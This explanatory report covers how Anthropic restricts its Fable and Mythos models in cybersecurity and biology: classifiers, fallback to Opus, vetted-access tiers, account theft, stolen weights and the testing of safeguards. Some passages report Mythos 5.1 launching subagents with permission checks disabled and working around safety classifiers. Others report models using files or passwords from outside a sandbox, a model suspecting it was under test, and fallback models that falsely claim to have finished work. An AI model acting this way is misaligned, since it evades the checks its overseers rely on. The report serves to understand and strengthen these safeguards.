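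Inspect's count of fallbacks can exceed the number of times a classifier fired, because it includes later turns that Anthropic's servers send straight to Opus after a flag. Inspect leaves the list of handoffs empty for those turns, so a researcher can separate them from new flags.

Without a fallback, Inspect normally treats a refusal as an ordinary answer, which usually scores zero. An optional setting turns refusals into errors. By default, the first error stops the evaluation, so a researcher who wants to collect all the refusals must also set Inspect to continue after errors.

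When Opus answers a flagged request, Anthropic's API does not report which category triggered the classifier, according to UK AISI. The researcher knows that Opus answered, but has to rerun the item with fallback turned off to see from the refusal whether the flag was for biology, cybersecurity or AI development.

People who use Claude through another company's product see a notice only if that company chooses to display one.

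## Lifting one domain's restrictions for vetted users

If Fable keeps passing her exploit requests to Opus 4.8, the programmer with the small online shop can also prove her identity to Anthropic and ask for looser cybersecurity restrictions on her account. If Anthropic approves, she can use its strongest model to check whether a suspected flaw in her login page is real. She still can't use it to build attack tools, because Anthropic reserves that work for organisations with professional testers. The biology restrictions on her account don't change.

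### What each group gets

The table shows what happens to a request in a restricted category on version 5.2, the current one in December 2026.

| Configuration | Restricted cybersecurity request | Restricted biology request |
|---|---|---|
| General access (Fable 5.2) | Opus 4.8 answers in Claude's apps; in the API, blocked unless the developer has set up fallback | Opus 5 answers in Claude's apps; in the API, blocked unless the developer has set up fallback |
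| Cyber restrictions relaxed (Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams) | Mythos answers if the customer's approval covers the work; otherwise still restricted | Still restricted; Anthropic doesn't specify a block or a fallback |
| Biology restrictions relaxed (Mythos 5.2 for vetted life scientists) | Still restricted; Anthropic doesn't specify a block or a fallback | Mythos answers if the request is professional research that the programme covers |

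Anthropic warns in *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, that even approved users may encounter refusals and classifier blocks. The guide names no fallback model for these users, so vetted customers' software should be able to handle an outright refusal.

Anthropic's earlier descriptions of Mythos conflict. At the June launch, Anthropic said its cybersecurity partners would get Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. But *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, written for developers, described Mythos 5 as having none of Fable's classifiers. Read literally, that would have given a bank's security team unrestricted access to biology too. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's safeguards restricted access to research biology and that Mythos 5.1 would have the same safeguards. The developer page was probably a simplification to explain that software calling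 Mythos didn't need the new refusal-handling code that Fable required.

The system card for version 5.1 contains a similar conflict. Anthropic first describes Mythos 5.1 as relaxing certain safeguards for vetted users, and a page later as having no safeguards. The second description fits Anthropic's cyber evaluations, which it ran with the safeguards off, but not what most customers receive. Since October, customers have needed a higher level of approval for exploit development than individuals can get.

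According to Anthropic's guide, approval for security teams changes only the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5.2, and the safeguards for other domains, such as research biology, still apply. The row for life scientists is based on the September announcement that they would get safeguards suited to professional research, with all other safeguards left in place. In November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 through the same programme.

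### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic chose the first Project Glasswing partners itself. It expected them to search their own code for flaws, test compiled programs, secure laptops and servers, and try to break into their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. After that, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. According to Becker's Hospital Review, their contracts included confidentiality terms that partners had requested, and Anthropic later adapted those terms so that partners could share threat information more widely.

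The Cyber Verification Program began in April as a separate scheme that anyone doing security work could apply to. It was free but covered only Opus and Sonnet models. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

On 6 October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members moved to the highest tier without a new review. The tiers now also cover Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

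| Tier | Main work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer |
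| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

An applicant signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and applies as a business or an individual. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant also describes the security work and accepts the programme's terms.

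Defense Access requires little beyond this and basic account security. For Red Team Access, an organisation must show that attacking systems is its real job. An established testing firm can do so with one credential in its own name, such as a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. An in-house team must document its company's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and show certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

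Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. The applicant must show that it has permission to test critical systems and list the tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Most companies that run critical infrastructure don't need this tier. For example, a power company can investigate an intrusion with Defense Access.

A public register of accredited testers gives Anthropic evidence from outside the conversation, which its classifiers lack. This evidence is about the tester's profession rather than any particular job, so an accredited tester could still use the model on a system without the owner's permission.

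Some activities remain off limits at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, but work for clients needs a separate application. In a *managed service*, the security firm's staff use the model and the client receives only a finished report or repair. In a *constrained product*, the client uses a tool that runs on the model but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic was not accepting applications for constrained products in early October, but by December it was accepting them for defensive work only. It doesn't yet allow vetted firms to sell products that let customers prompt the model freely,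 which would extend the firm's access to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

### The life sciences programme

A laboratory without access to Mythos loses a lot. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly 50% of the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. In August, biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models, except for the first few participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic was setting up with the US government.

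Anthropic's plans for these scientists became more cautious over the summer. In June it intended to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for them, but by September it was describing safeguards designed for professional research and development. Without a classifier, the model's own refusals would be the main barrier to a request for help with a known weapon. A classifier adjusted for professionals can block that request and still let a gene therapist work on viral shells.

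The September announcement didn't include a list of accepted evidence like the one for security teams, so laboratories couldn't tell from it whether they were likely to qualify. Anthropic said only that it had enrolled the first participants and planned to open the programme to more scientists. By November it was inviting organisations in biomedical research to apply.

Anthropic also considered exceptions for individual projects. It told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that they might be eligible for exemptions if their work triggered the biology classifiers. Such an exemption is easier to justify than general access to biology because the reviewers know what the scientists intend to do.

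### OpenAI's programmes

In February, programmers had to join a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex. On 30 April OpenAI limited a more specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, AppSec Santa reported.

In the spring, Tech Jacks Solutions contrasted OpenAI's plan for thousands of verified defenders with Anthropic's few dozen partners. It rightly warned that thousands of people are harder to verify than forty, and that a large programme is harder for outsiders to audit. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach by letting individuals apply for Defense Access to its strongest model, but it still keeps the most dangerous work for smaller groups.

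OpenAI is more selective in biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which excludes biologists working alone. Before granting access, OpenAI considers factors including an institution's biosafety and security controls. OpenAI admits that its ordinary safeguards can seriously hinder researchers doing beneficial work.

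### What replaces the classifier

When Anthropic relaxes a classifier for a customer, it loses a check that operates before the answer is complete. The model can still refuse, but it cannot confirm a claim of permission. In testing, Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Anthropic therefore relies more on records that may reveal misuse and on contracts that let it remove a customer for it.

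Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default. Such records can reveal patterns that suggest a criminal campaign, such as one account scanning forty unrelated companies in a week, even though each request to scan a network may look ordinary on its own. In June, Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored prompts and answers, to log every time an employee looks at them, and to delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases.

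But an investigator who finds an exploit in last week's records can't undo its release. Closing the account may prevent the next attack, so reviewing records afterwards suits crimes that take many steps. It gives less protection in biology, where one good answer might remove the obstacle holding up a dangerous project. The 30-day limit also helps a patient attacker who spreads the work over several months.

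Retaining a defender's conversations creates a security risk because they may describe unrepaired flaws, which anyone who stole the records could use to break in. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raised a different concern, that safety monitoring is now closely tied to potential government visibility.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the records on cloud servers it controls, and automated monitoring checks them there. The customer's own staff do any human review by default. This keeps the records away from Anthropic's employees, but a dishonest customer may be reviewing its own misuse. The system was not yet generally available in early December.

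In the meantime, organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos may use the cyber programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Only these organisations can join on Amazon Bedrock, because the platform doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that Anthropic otherwise requires. Anthropic is trusting these customers more because of who they are, even though it can check less of their activity.

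### Access through a narrow product

A company can also benefit from Mythos without having direct access to it. Claude Security, an Anthropic product for customers on the Enterprise plan, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. It has run on Mythos since 21 August and now uses Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported that customers don't need to join the Cyber Verification Program to use Claude Security.

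An administrator turns the product on, and a user chooses which code to scan. For each flaw found, the user receives its type, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. To work on the fix, the user opens Claude Code with any model the company can already use. A person must approve every change.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards something harmful. A user who can receive only a list of flaws and repairs has no way to ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

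Offering Mythos through Claude Security is probably the safest way to reach a large number of defenders. Customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks while it still ran on Opus 4.8, before the switch to Mythos, according to CyberScoop. The product combines finding flaws with fixing them, which matters because finding a flaw is of little use until someone fixes it.

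A list of flaws can still help an attacker. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns, but a criminal with an Enterprise account might scan a popular open-source program to find its flaws. The extra risk is modest, because Fable already lets anyone look for flaws in source code, and the criminal would still have to build the exploit elsewhere.

Claude Security also can't do many of a security team's jobs, such as tracing an intruder through a network or testing whether an alarm goes off. Those jobs need a model that responds to new instructions, so the product reduces the demand for vetted access but doesn't eliminate it.

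### Who is left out

Small teams have a better chance of getting access now than in April, when Anthropic gave it only to organisations it had chosen. An open-source maintainer can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Subscribers on the cheapest paid plan have to buy usage credits to use Mythos 5.2.

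Access for professional attack work is much more restricted. A testing firm without an established credential can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publicly advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. A skilled tester who works alone can't meet that standard, even with the same certificates as the firm's testers. A freelance bug hunter can use Mythos to check that a reported flaw is real, but not for the exploit work that an employed competitor can do.

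Anthropic can partly defend treating organisations differently from freelancers. People in an organisation may notice a colleague's misuse, and Anthropic requires the organisation to run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. But experienced freelancers often have long public records of finding and responsibly reporting flaws. Anthropic could accept such a record, together with stricter account security, for a small version of Red Team Access for individuals.

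Claude Security doesn't fill the gap, because it requires the Enterprise plan. In August Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, but planned to start with a few large grants to organisations that help maintainers. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone may benefit from those organisations' repairs without gaining any control over the model.

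Defenders outside the United States have faced further limits. Project Glasswing's June expansion added organisations from more than fifteen countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the White House then barred foreign nationals from the models. Mythos 5.1 was limited to US organisations at its release, and in October Anthropic was still working with the US government to make more organisations in the US and abroad eligible for Specialized Access.

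Its guide sets no nationality requirement for Defense Access and accepts national identity cards as well as passports. However, an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. A hospital may therefore be refused access because of its country's laws, even if its own security is good. The concern is still reasonable, because a government that can order a company to hand over its account may give that access to its own hackers.

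### Who decides what counts as defence

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access gives AI companies power over the security industry. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on which models they may use. Testers with Mythos may find flaws that equally skilled testers at another firm miss because they have only Opus 4.8.

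Anthropic also has its own interests in these decisions, because it sells Claude Security while deciding which security companies may build products on Mythos. Claude Security had Mythos in August, more than a month before outside companies could submit a full application to build similar products, although Anthropic was already working with selected partners. Anthropic does apply much the same limit to its own product, since Claude Security's customers can't prompt Mythos either.

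Published criteria make favouritism harder, because a firm with an accepted accreditation knows what to submit and can complain publicly if Anthropic turns it down. The criteria still leave plenty of room for judgement. Anthropic may reject organisations whose main business isn't defence, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It can't tell from a customer list whether such a company is protecting an army's hospital records or preparing attacks on another country.

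Vetted access requires someone to make these judgements, and the developer knows the most about what its model can do, but that doesn't mean it should have the final word. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, who can now send better evidence only to the company that rejected them.

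### Stolen and misused accounts

A thief who takes over a vetted account can use the model for anything the account's owner is allowed to do, without needing a jailbreak. Vetting the owner can't prevent this, and the danger grows with the size of the programme. If thieves took over one in 1,000 approved accounts each year (an invented rate), a programme with 50 organisations of 25 users each would have 1,250 accounts and about one theft a year. With 5,000 such organisations, it would have 125,000 accounts and about 125 thefts a year.

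In one reported example of this risk, according to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch.

Anthropic asks customers to protect their accounts more carefully as their access grows. Defense Access customers must give a second proof of identity at login and replace their API keys (the secret codes that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, they must also use a login method that resists phishing through fake websites, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access customers must also use centrally managed devices with malware protection.

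These measures make theft harder, but the organisation itself attests to many of them. They do little to stop an approved employee from selling exploits. Background checks may catch someone with a criminal past, but not someone who turns dishonest later. The user limits help more, because a manager can monitor 25 people more easily than several thousand.

Lifting restrictions in only one domain limits the damage when these precautions fail. Someone who steals a bank tester's account can use Mythos to build exploits until Anthropic or the bank notices, but the biology classifiers would still apply.

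## Keeping different restriction levels apart on the same model

The biology classifiers have to check every request from a bank tester's account to protect against someone who steals it. Every configuration uses the same weights, so software outside the model has to match each request to the customer's approval and run the right classifiers, whichever app or cloud platform the customer uses.

### Requests that fall in two domains

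Suppose a laboratory hires a security firm to test its DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA strands from a sequence entered on a computer. Anthropic has approved the firm's tester to use Mythos for attack work but has not relaxed any of the account's biology restrictions. Most of the job is ordinary network security, such as checking who can log in. But the machine's software also screens orders for dangerous sequences, and the laboratory wants to know whether an intruder could interfere with the screening. Anthropic treats the ability to design DNA that escapes screening as evidence about biological weapons risk, so parts of the job come close to a subject for which nobody has vetted the tester.

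A developer could apply either of two rules to a request that touches more than one domain. Under *strictest domain wins*, the request has to pass the restrictions that apply to the user in all of those domains. Under *clearance wins*, approval in one of them is enough.

| The tester asks | Domains | Strictest domain wins | Clearance wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the control computer accept weak passwords? | Cybersecurity | Mythos answers | Mythos answers |
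| Could an intruder turn off the screening software? | Cybersecurity, with biology in the background | Mythos answers unless the biology classifier flags the request | Mythos answers |
| Which dangerous sequences would the screening miss? | Biology, as part of a security review | Restricted | Mythos answers |

The tester would prefer the clearance rule, because under the strict rule the biology classifier may block the question about turning off the screening software, even though the answer would make the laboratory safer. But the clearance rule would also give the tester expert help with dangerous sequences based on evidence about network testing. Because so much laboratory equipment runs on software, many biology questions could pass as security questions, and approval for cybersecurity would gradually become approval for both domains.

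The strict rule is the better default when one of the domains is biology, because a mistaken answer might help someone make a weapon, which is worse than delaying a security review with a mistaken block. The choice of rule matters less for a biologist who wants to repair the synthesiser's software, because Fable already allows secure coding and patching for everyone.

Anthropic's arrangement amounts to the strict rule. When it audited Mythos 5.1 with safeguards on, it switched off only the cyber classifiers, so any of the others could still stop a conversation. Flagged requests in that audit did not go to a weaker model. If Mythos works the same way for customers, the vetted tester gets no answer to a question that Fable would have passed to Opus 5 for any member of the public, though the tester can still ask an Opus model directly.

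An overlap shows up as a refusal in an unexpected category. A tester who asks about login code and gets a refusal marked "bio" knows the biology classifier caused it, and can leave out laboratory data that the security review doesn't need. According to Anthropic's API documentation, the record of each handoff to a fallback model also includes the category, though UK AISI's guide to Inspect describes the category as missing from that record.

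The API reports at most one category per refusal, and for Fable that category determines the recommended fallback model. If the API reports a request involving both exploits and biology as "bio", the request could go to Opus 5, the stronger of the two fallback models at building exploits. Opus 5's own cyber classifiers would then have to catch the exploit. Anthropic could rely less on this second check by reporting every category that applies and choosing a fallback model that is weak enough in all of them.

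A firm that regularly tests laboratory equipment would presumably need approval from both of Anthropic's vetted-access programmes. But the firm would then have access to two dangerous domains, which separate programmes are supposed to make rare. It would be safer to approve a few people for one named job and end their approval when the contract ends. Reviewers who know the machine and the client can judge a question about the machine's screening far better than a classifier.

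### Restricted text left in the conversation

A restriction can also affect later requests that have nothing to do with its domain, because Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads. Suppose the programmer with the online shop uploads a consultant's security report that contains a working exploit, then asks Fable to rewrite the page on delivery charges. The classifier may flag this second request because the exploit is still in the conversation.

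She has reason to suspect this problem when a block is unrelated to her latest message. To check, she can ask the same question in a new conversation without the report. If Fable answers, something in the old conversation caused the block. If the classifier flags the question again, the cause may be in Claude's memory or a connected service such as her email, since both can supply text to a new conversation.

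How a user can resolve a mistaken block depends on where the text that triggered it is. If it's in the conversation, they can edit the earlier message or leave out an uploaded file that the new task doesn't need. If it comes from memory or a connected service, starting a new conversation won't be enough, and they have to remove the text at its source or report the block as a mistake.

Anthropic can't just have the classifier ignore older text, because the model can still use that text in its answer. A better classifier would check whether the new answer draws on the restricted material, as an improved version of the exploit does and a page about delivery charges doesn't. The exchange classifiers that Anthropic's researchers described in January already read the answer together with the conversation, so they have the information they need to judge this. They will still make mistakes when a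 harmless answer has to discuss the restricted text, such as a summary of the consultant's report for the programmer's insurer.

Documents also move between people with different levels of access. A vetted tester may use Mythos to write a report with a working exploit, then send it to a colleague who has only Fable. If the colleague asks Fable for a summary, the classifier may block the request, but the colleague already has the exploit. Anthropic's restrictions control what people can ask the model to do, so their employer has to control who can open the reports.

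### Different restrictions on different surfaces

Customers can use Fable through Claude's apps, Anthropic's developer platform and several cloud providers, and an update may not reach all of them at the same time. When the August biology classifier went live on Anthropic's own products, the cloud platforms still had the June version. As a result, Fable could explain a laboratory result to a nurse using the Claude app, while the June classifier could block the same question from a colleague using a hospital tool built on Amazon Bedrock.

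This difference may have lasted more than three weeks. Anthropic's help page still listed the cloud platforms as "to follow" in an edition that covers Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, though that line may have been out of date.

A slow rollout is more dangerous when an update tightens a restriction, because attackers can look for a platform that still has the old safeguards. If the update loosens a restriction, the delay inconveniences honest users. Anthropic says that after the June suspension it restored Fable 5 on its own products first, and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms later. Whatever the reason for the delay, it kept attackers from using those platforms to reach Fable without the safeguards Anthropic had just added. When a change is urgent, a developer can sensibly keep the model off a platform until the stricter safeguards are in place there, and add looser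 ones when they are ready.

Two customers may have different protections even on the same surface. With version 5.1, Anthropic introduced a measure that makes it harder to copy Claude's reasoning through the API, but applied it only to accounts created from 1 September onwards. It exempted existing accounts to avoid disrupting software that depends on the old behavior, and plans to apply the measure to everyone with future models. Until then, an older account is more useful to someone trying to copy the model, and a test on a new account will overstate how well Anthropic prevents copying through older ones.

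A company can detect these differences by sending the same harmless questions through every surface and account type it uses. If Fable answers 98 of 100 basic health questions in one place and 70 in another, the safeguards probably differ. The company should repeat the test after each announced change. Anthropic could make the cause easier to find by adding the classifier version to each response. Its documented response format includes the name of the model that answered, but not the classifier version.

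Some differences come from the type of request. Anthropic's API can process a *batch*, a large set of requests that don't need immediate answers, but its servers can't retry blocked batch requests on a weaker model. A batch request that includes the fallback setting returns an error. A request without the setting returns the result "succeeded" even if a classifier blocked it. A hospital that has Fable summarise 10,000 letters overnight could therefore be missing some summaries in the morning, even though its software recorded no failures. The hospital can search the results for refusals and resubmit those letters to a fallback model.

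An agent can give part of its job to a *subagent*, a separate call to a model. If that call is made from inside a tool, the main agent's fallback setting does not apply to it. Suppose an agent reviewing a company's website asks a subagent to examine the server logs. If a classifier blocks the subagent, the main agent gets nothing back and writes the review without the logs. The company may notice only that one part of the review is thinner than the rest.

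In this example, the company loses some work, but the restriction holds because the classifier checked the subagent's request. The company can avoid losing work by giving each subagent's calls their own fallback setting and having the main agent's software treat an empty result as unfinished work.

A subagent that ran with fewer checks than the agent that started it would be worse. In internal use, Anthropic found very rare cases of Mythos 5.1 launching subagents with permission checks disabled, and rare cases of it working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. Many of these checks seem to have governed what an agent may do on a computer, such as running a command without approval, rather than which subjects it may discuss.

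The cases are still a good reason to run domain classifiers on the developer's servers, where an agent can't change their settings. Newer models may also stay within such limits more often. Help Net Security reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment, where most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, so the drop may overstate the change in its ordinary behavior.

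### When the fallback model behaves differently

A model's *alignment* is how well its behavior matches what its developer intends, including whether it deceives users or takes actions they haven't approved. Anthropic measures this with an automated audit, in which investigator models test the model in many scenarios and score its behavior on a scale up to 10. Lower scores are better for most kinds of misconduct. The main audit of Mythos 5.1 included about 4,100 investigations, most with many conversations each.

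That audit couldn't show what happens when a classifier interrupts the model, so Anthropic ran a smaller audit of the whole system, with about 720 investigations per model. Fable 5.1 had all its classifiers and its usual fallback models, and Opus 5 also handled requests about AI development. Mythos 5.1 had every classifier except the cyber ones and could not fall back to another model.

Anthropic found that fallback caused minor regressions on several measures. The fallback model, which continued the conversation after the switch, was sometimes less aligned than Fable. Opus 4.8 is the more likely source of the regressions, because Opus 5 did slightly better overall than Mythos 5.1 in the main audit. Anthropic had seen similar regressions when it tested fallback from Opus 5.

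The fallback model is also less capable, which limits what an attacker can gain from its worse behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable wrongly helps with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and causes 100 units of harm when it does. The fallback model wrongly helps with 3 in 1,000 but causes only 10 units each time. Over 1,000 harmful requests, Fable would cause 100 units of harm and the fallback model 30. Anthropic similarly says of its own results that, at scores this low, the measures of misuse mostly reflect whether a model is willing to give slight help, not how dangerous that help is.

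But a model's low capability gives honest users much less protection from its careless behavior. A model can delete the wrong files or falsely claim to have finished a job without knowing any advanced biology. If a classifier interrupts Fable halfway through a long programming task, the weaker model may take over with access to the same files. The customer may have chosen Fable partly for its record of respecting instructions, and that record doesn't apply to the weaker model.

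The audit also found slightly more forbidden offensive cyber activity with Mythos 5.1 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributes the difference to the missing cyber classifiers. Vetted security teams can expect some increase too, because relaxing a classifier for legitimate attack work also weakens a check on work that remains forbidden. The increase should be smaller for customers approved for only some kinds of cyber work, since they keep part of the protection that Anthropic switched off for the audit.

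Users may notice a change in how carefully the model follows instructions soon after a notice that Opus has taken over. Developers can prepare by testing their product with a fallback model as well as with Fable, then naming that model in their settings so that a change in Anthropic's recommendations doesn't switch the product to one they haven't tested. If an agent can delete records or send payments, pausing it after a block is safer than letting another model continue with the same permissions.

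This problem may grow as Anthropic improves its models. In June, the company said that its apps fall back to the most recent Opus model. That rule would have failed on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic ran and reported, and it needed the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable. The apps would have sent blocked exploit requests to a model at least as good at building exploits as Fable.

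An older fallback model doesn't benefit from later improvements in alignment unless Anthropic retrains it. Anthropic could instead build a fallback model with its latest alignment training but weak skills in the restricted domains. This would take extra work, and Anthropic might need one model that is weak at developing exploits and another that is weak at biology. But users switched to a fallback would no longer have to accept worse behavior along with the weaker skills.

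### Judging requests one at a time

Requests that look harmless separately can add up to something harmful. This limits any classifier that judges each exchange on its own, and a stricter threshold would mostly block more innocent people. Anthropic accounts for this problem when it measures biological and chemical risk, by studying whether a model can help someone through long, multi-step tasks as well as whether it answers a single dangerous question.

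Such misuse shows up as a pattern in an account's history, which reviewers can look for in Anthropic's 30-day records. They should see flags from every domain together, because a team that looks only at cyber flags may miss a pattern that also involves biology. They also need other evidence before they accuse anyone, since a student taking courses in computer security and microbiology would produce flags in both domains.

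### Stolen weights remove every restriction

All these remedies work only if requests pass through systems that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on other computers, with no classifiers, approvals or monitoring. Theft would remove the restrictions in every domain at once, while a jailbreak of the cyber safeguards leaves the biology classifiers in place.

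Some refusals would remain in the stolen model because training puts them in the weights, but they would offer little protection, since a thief could retrain the model. These refusals also don't necessarily get stronger with each release. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without its extra production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also has to protect its helpful-only test variants from theft, and those lack even these refusals.

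States are the most serious concern. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says several states probably have active programmes to develop biological and chemical weapons. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic warned, with qualifications, that a highly sophisticated and determined state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities.

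Anthropic did not believe that such states were making these attempts a priority, or that the risk of access was higher than for other models then generally available. It rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models, and said this judgement was significantly uncertain.

The comparison with other developers offers limited reassurance. If a state is equally likely to steal either of two models, the theft of the more capable one does more damage, and Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. The judgement about states' priorities could also go out of date quickly, because states have more reason to steal a more useful model.

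Anthropic might never see the theft in its request records, because the thief would send requests to a private copy. It would have to detect the intrusion, for instance by noticing an unusual transfer of data from the computers that store the weights. Offering the model through several cloud providers probably makes this harder, because more computers handle the weights and more organisations have to protect them.

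The main way to prevent the theft is to limit which people and programs can read or copy the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among its blocking measures for internal use, along with sandboxes and code review. Such measures also have to work against employees and AI agents inside the company, which may already have access that an outside attacker would need to obtain.

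Anthropic can retrain a classifier after a jailbreak and close an account after a misuse report, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. Even a limit built in during training, like the one on some of version 5.2's AI research skills, might not last, because the thief could try to train the missing skills back in.

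## Testing whether each restriction holds

When a request reaches Anthropic's servers, the restriction works only as well as the classifiers that check the request. Anthropic says the safeguards on version 5.2, the newest release, are as robust as before, but they still make mistakes. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* describes an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 handed Opus 4.8 a request for an application-hardening plan. Hardening a program makes it harder to attack, and Anthropic's policy allows defensive work of this kind, so this was probably a false positive.

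Anthropic found that the techniques it uses against distillation in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data real copiers collected by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security. A copier who would otherwise have collected a million answers could still get between 10,000 and 100,000.

The UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were among the outside groups that tested version 5.2 before its release. They tested the underlying model alone, so their results can't show how well Fable's classifiers work.

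### Four measurements and the right configuration for each

Anyone judging a restriction needs to know what the model can do without it, how many restricted requests the classifier flags, how much legitimate work it interrupts, and how well it resists attempts to bypass it. Each measurement needs a particular configuration.

| Measurement | What to test | How the wrong configuration misleads |
|---|---|---|
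| Ability | The underlying model with the relevant classifiers off, ideally in a helpful-only variant | With Fable, the model looks about as weak as its fallback |
| Recall | Fable with the classifiers that customers get, recording every flag | With Mythos, relaxed classifiers look like missed requests |
| False positives | The same Fable configuration, on ordinary legitimate work | With Mythos, wrongful blocks seem to have almost disappeared |
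| Resistance to attack | The exact system on sale, including its probe | With a similar system, testers may miss a weakness or find one that customers' version lacks |

Anthropic ran its published cyber ability tests on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, and gave no separate cyber scores for Fable. Because Opus 4.8 answers the cyber requests that Fable's classifiers flag, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. The conclusion holds for someone who asks openly for an exploit, but not for an attacker who gets past the classifiers.

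Even a test of the model's abilities with every restriction off may understate what a determined group could do. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that teams in its November biology exercise had significant trouble with the product and its tools. A group with better tools might get more out of the same model.

You can't always tell from a product's name which configuration Anthropic tested. In September, Anthropic reported how often several models avoided helping with harmful requests sent through the API. Fable 5.1, tested without its production safeguards, did so 94.67% of the time. Fable 5 did so 96.94% of the time, but that figure is identical to one from June, when Anthropic described its Fable results as having the classifiers active. Mythos 5 is a fairer comparison because Anthropic also tested it without safeguards, and it scored 97.09%. The model's own refusals therefore became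 somewhat weaker, but the scores don't show that Fable's classifiers did.

### Reading a restricted model's benchmark score

A benchmark score for Fable with fallback turned on is a mixture of two models' work. If each task goes entirely to one model or the other, the score is

S = (1 − f) × A + f × B

Here *f* is the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, *A* is Fable's score on the unflagged tasks, and *B* is the fallback model's score on the flagged ones.

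Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifiers flag 20% of the tasks in a test. Fable scores 90% on the unflagged tasks and Opus scores 40% on the flagged ones, for a total of 80%. If Anthropic then loosens the classifiers to flag only 10%, and both scores stay the same, the total rises to 85%. A reader who sees only the totals would think the model had improved, although neither model has changed.

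With fallback off, the flagged tasks score zero and the original total is 72%. A low score on a hacking benchmark may therefore mean that the classifiers worked well, so it can't establish that the model is bad at hacking.

### How many restricted requests the classifiers flag

In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on examples of prohibited cyber activity and of the high-risk dual-use work that it blocks for the public. They reached the top of the scale, which is a good result but means the test can no longer measure whether a later version is better.

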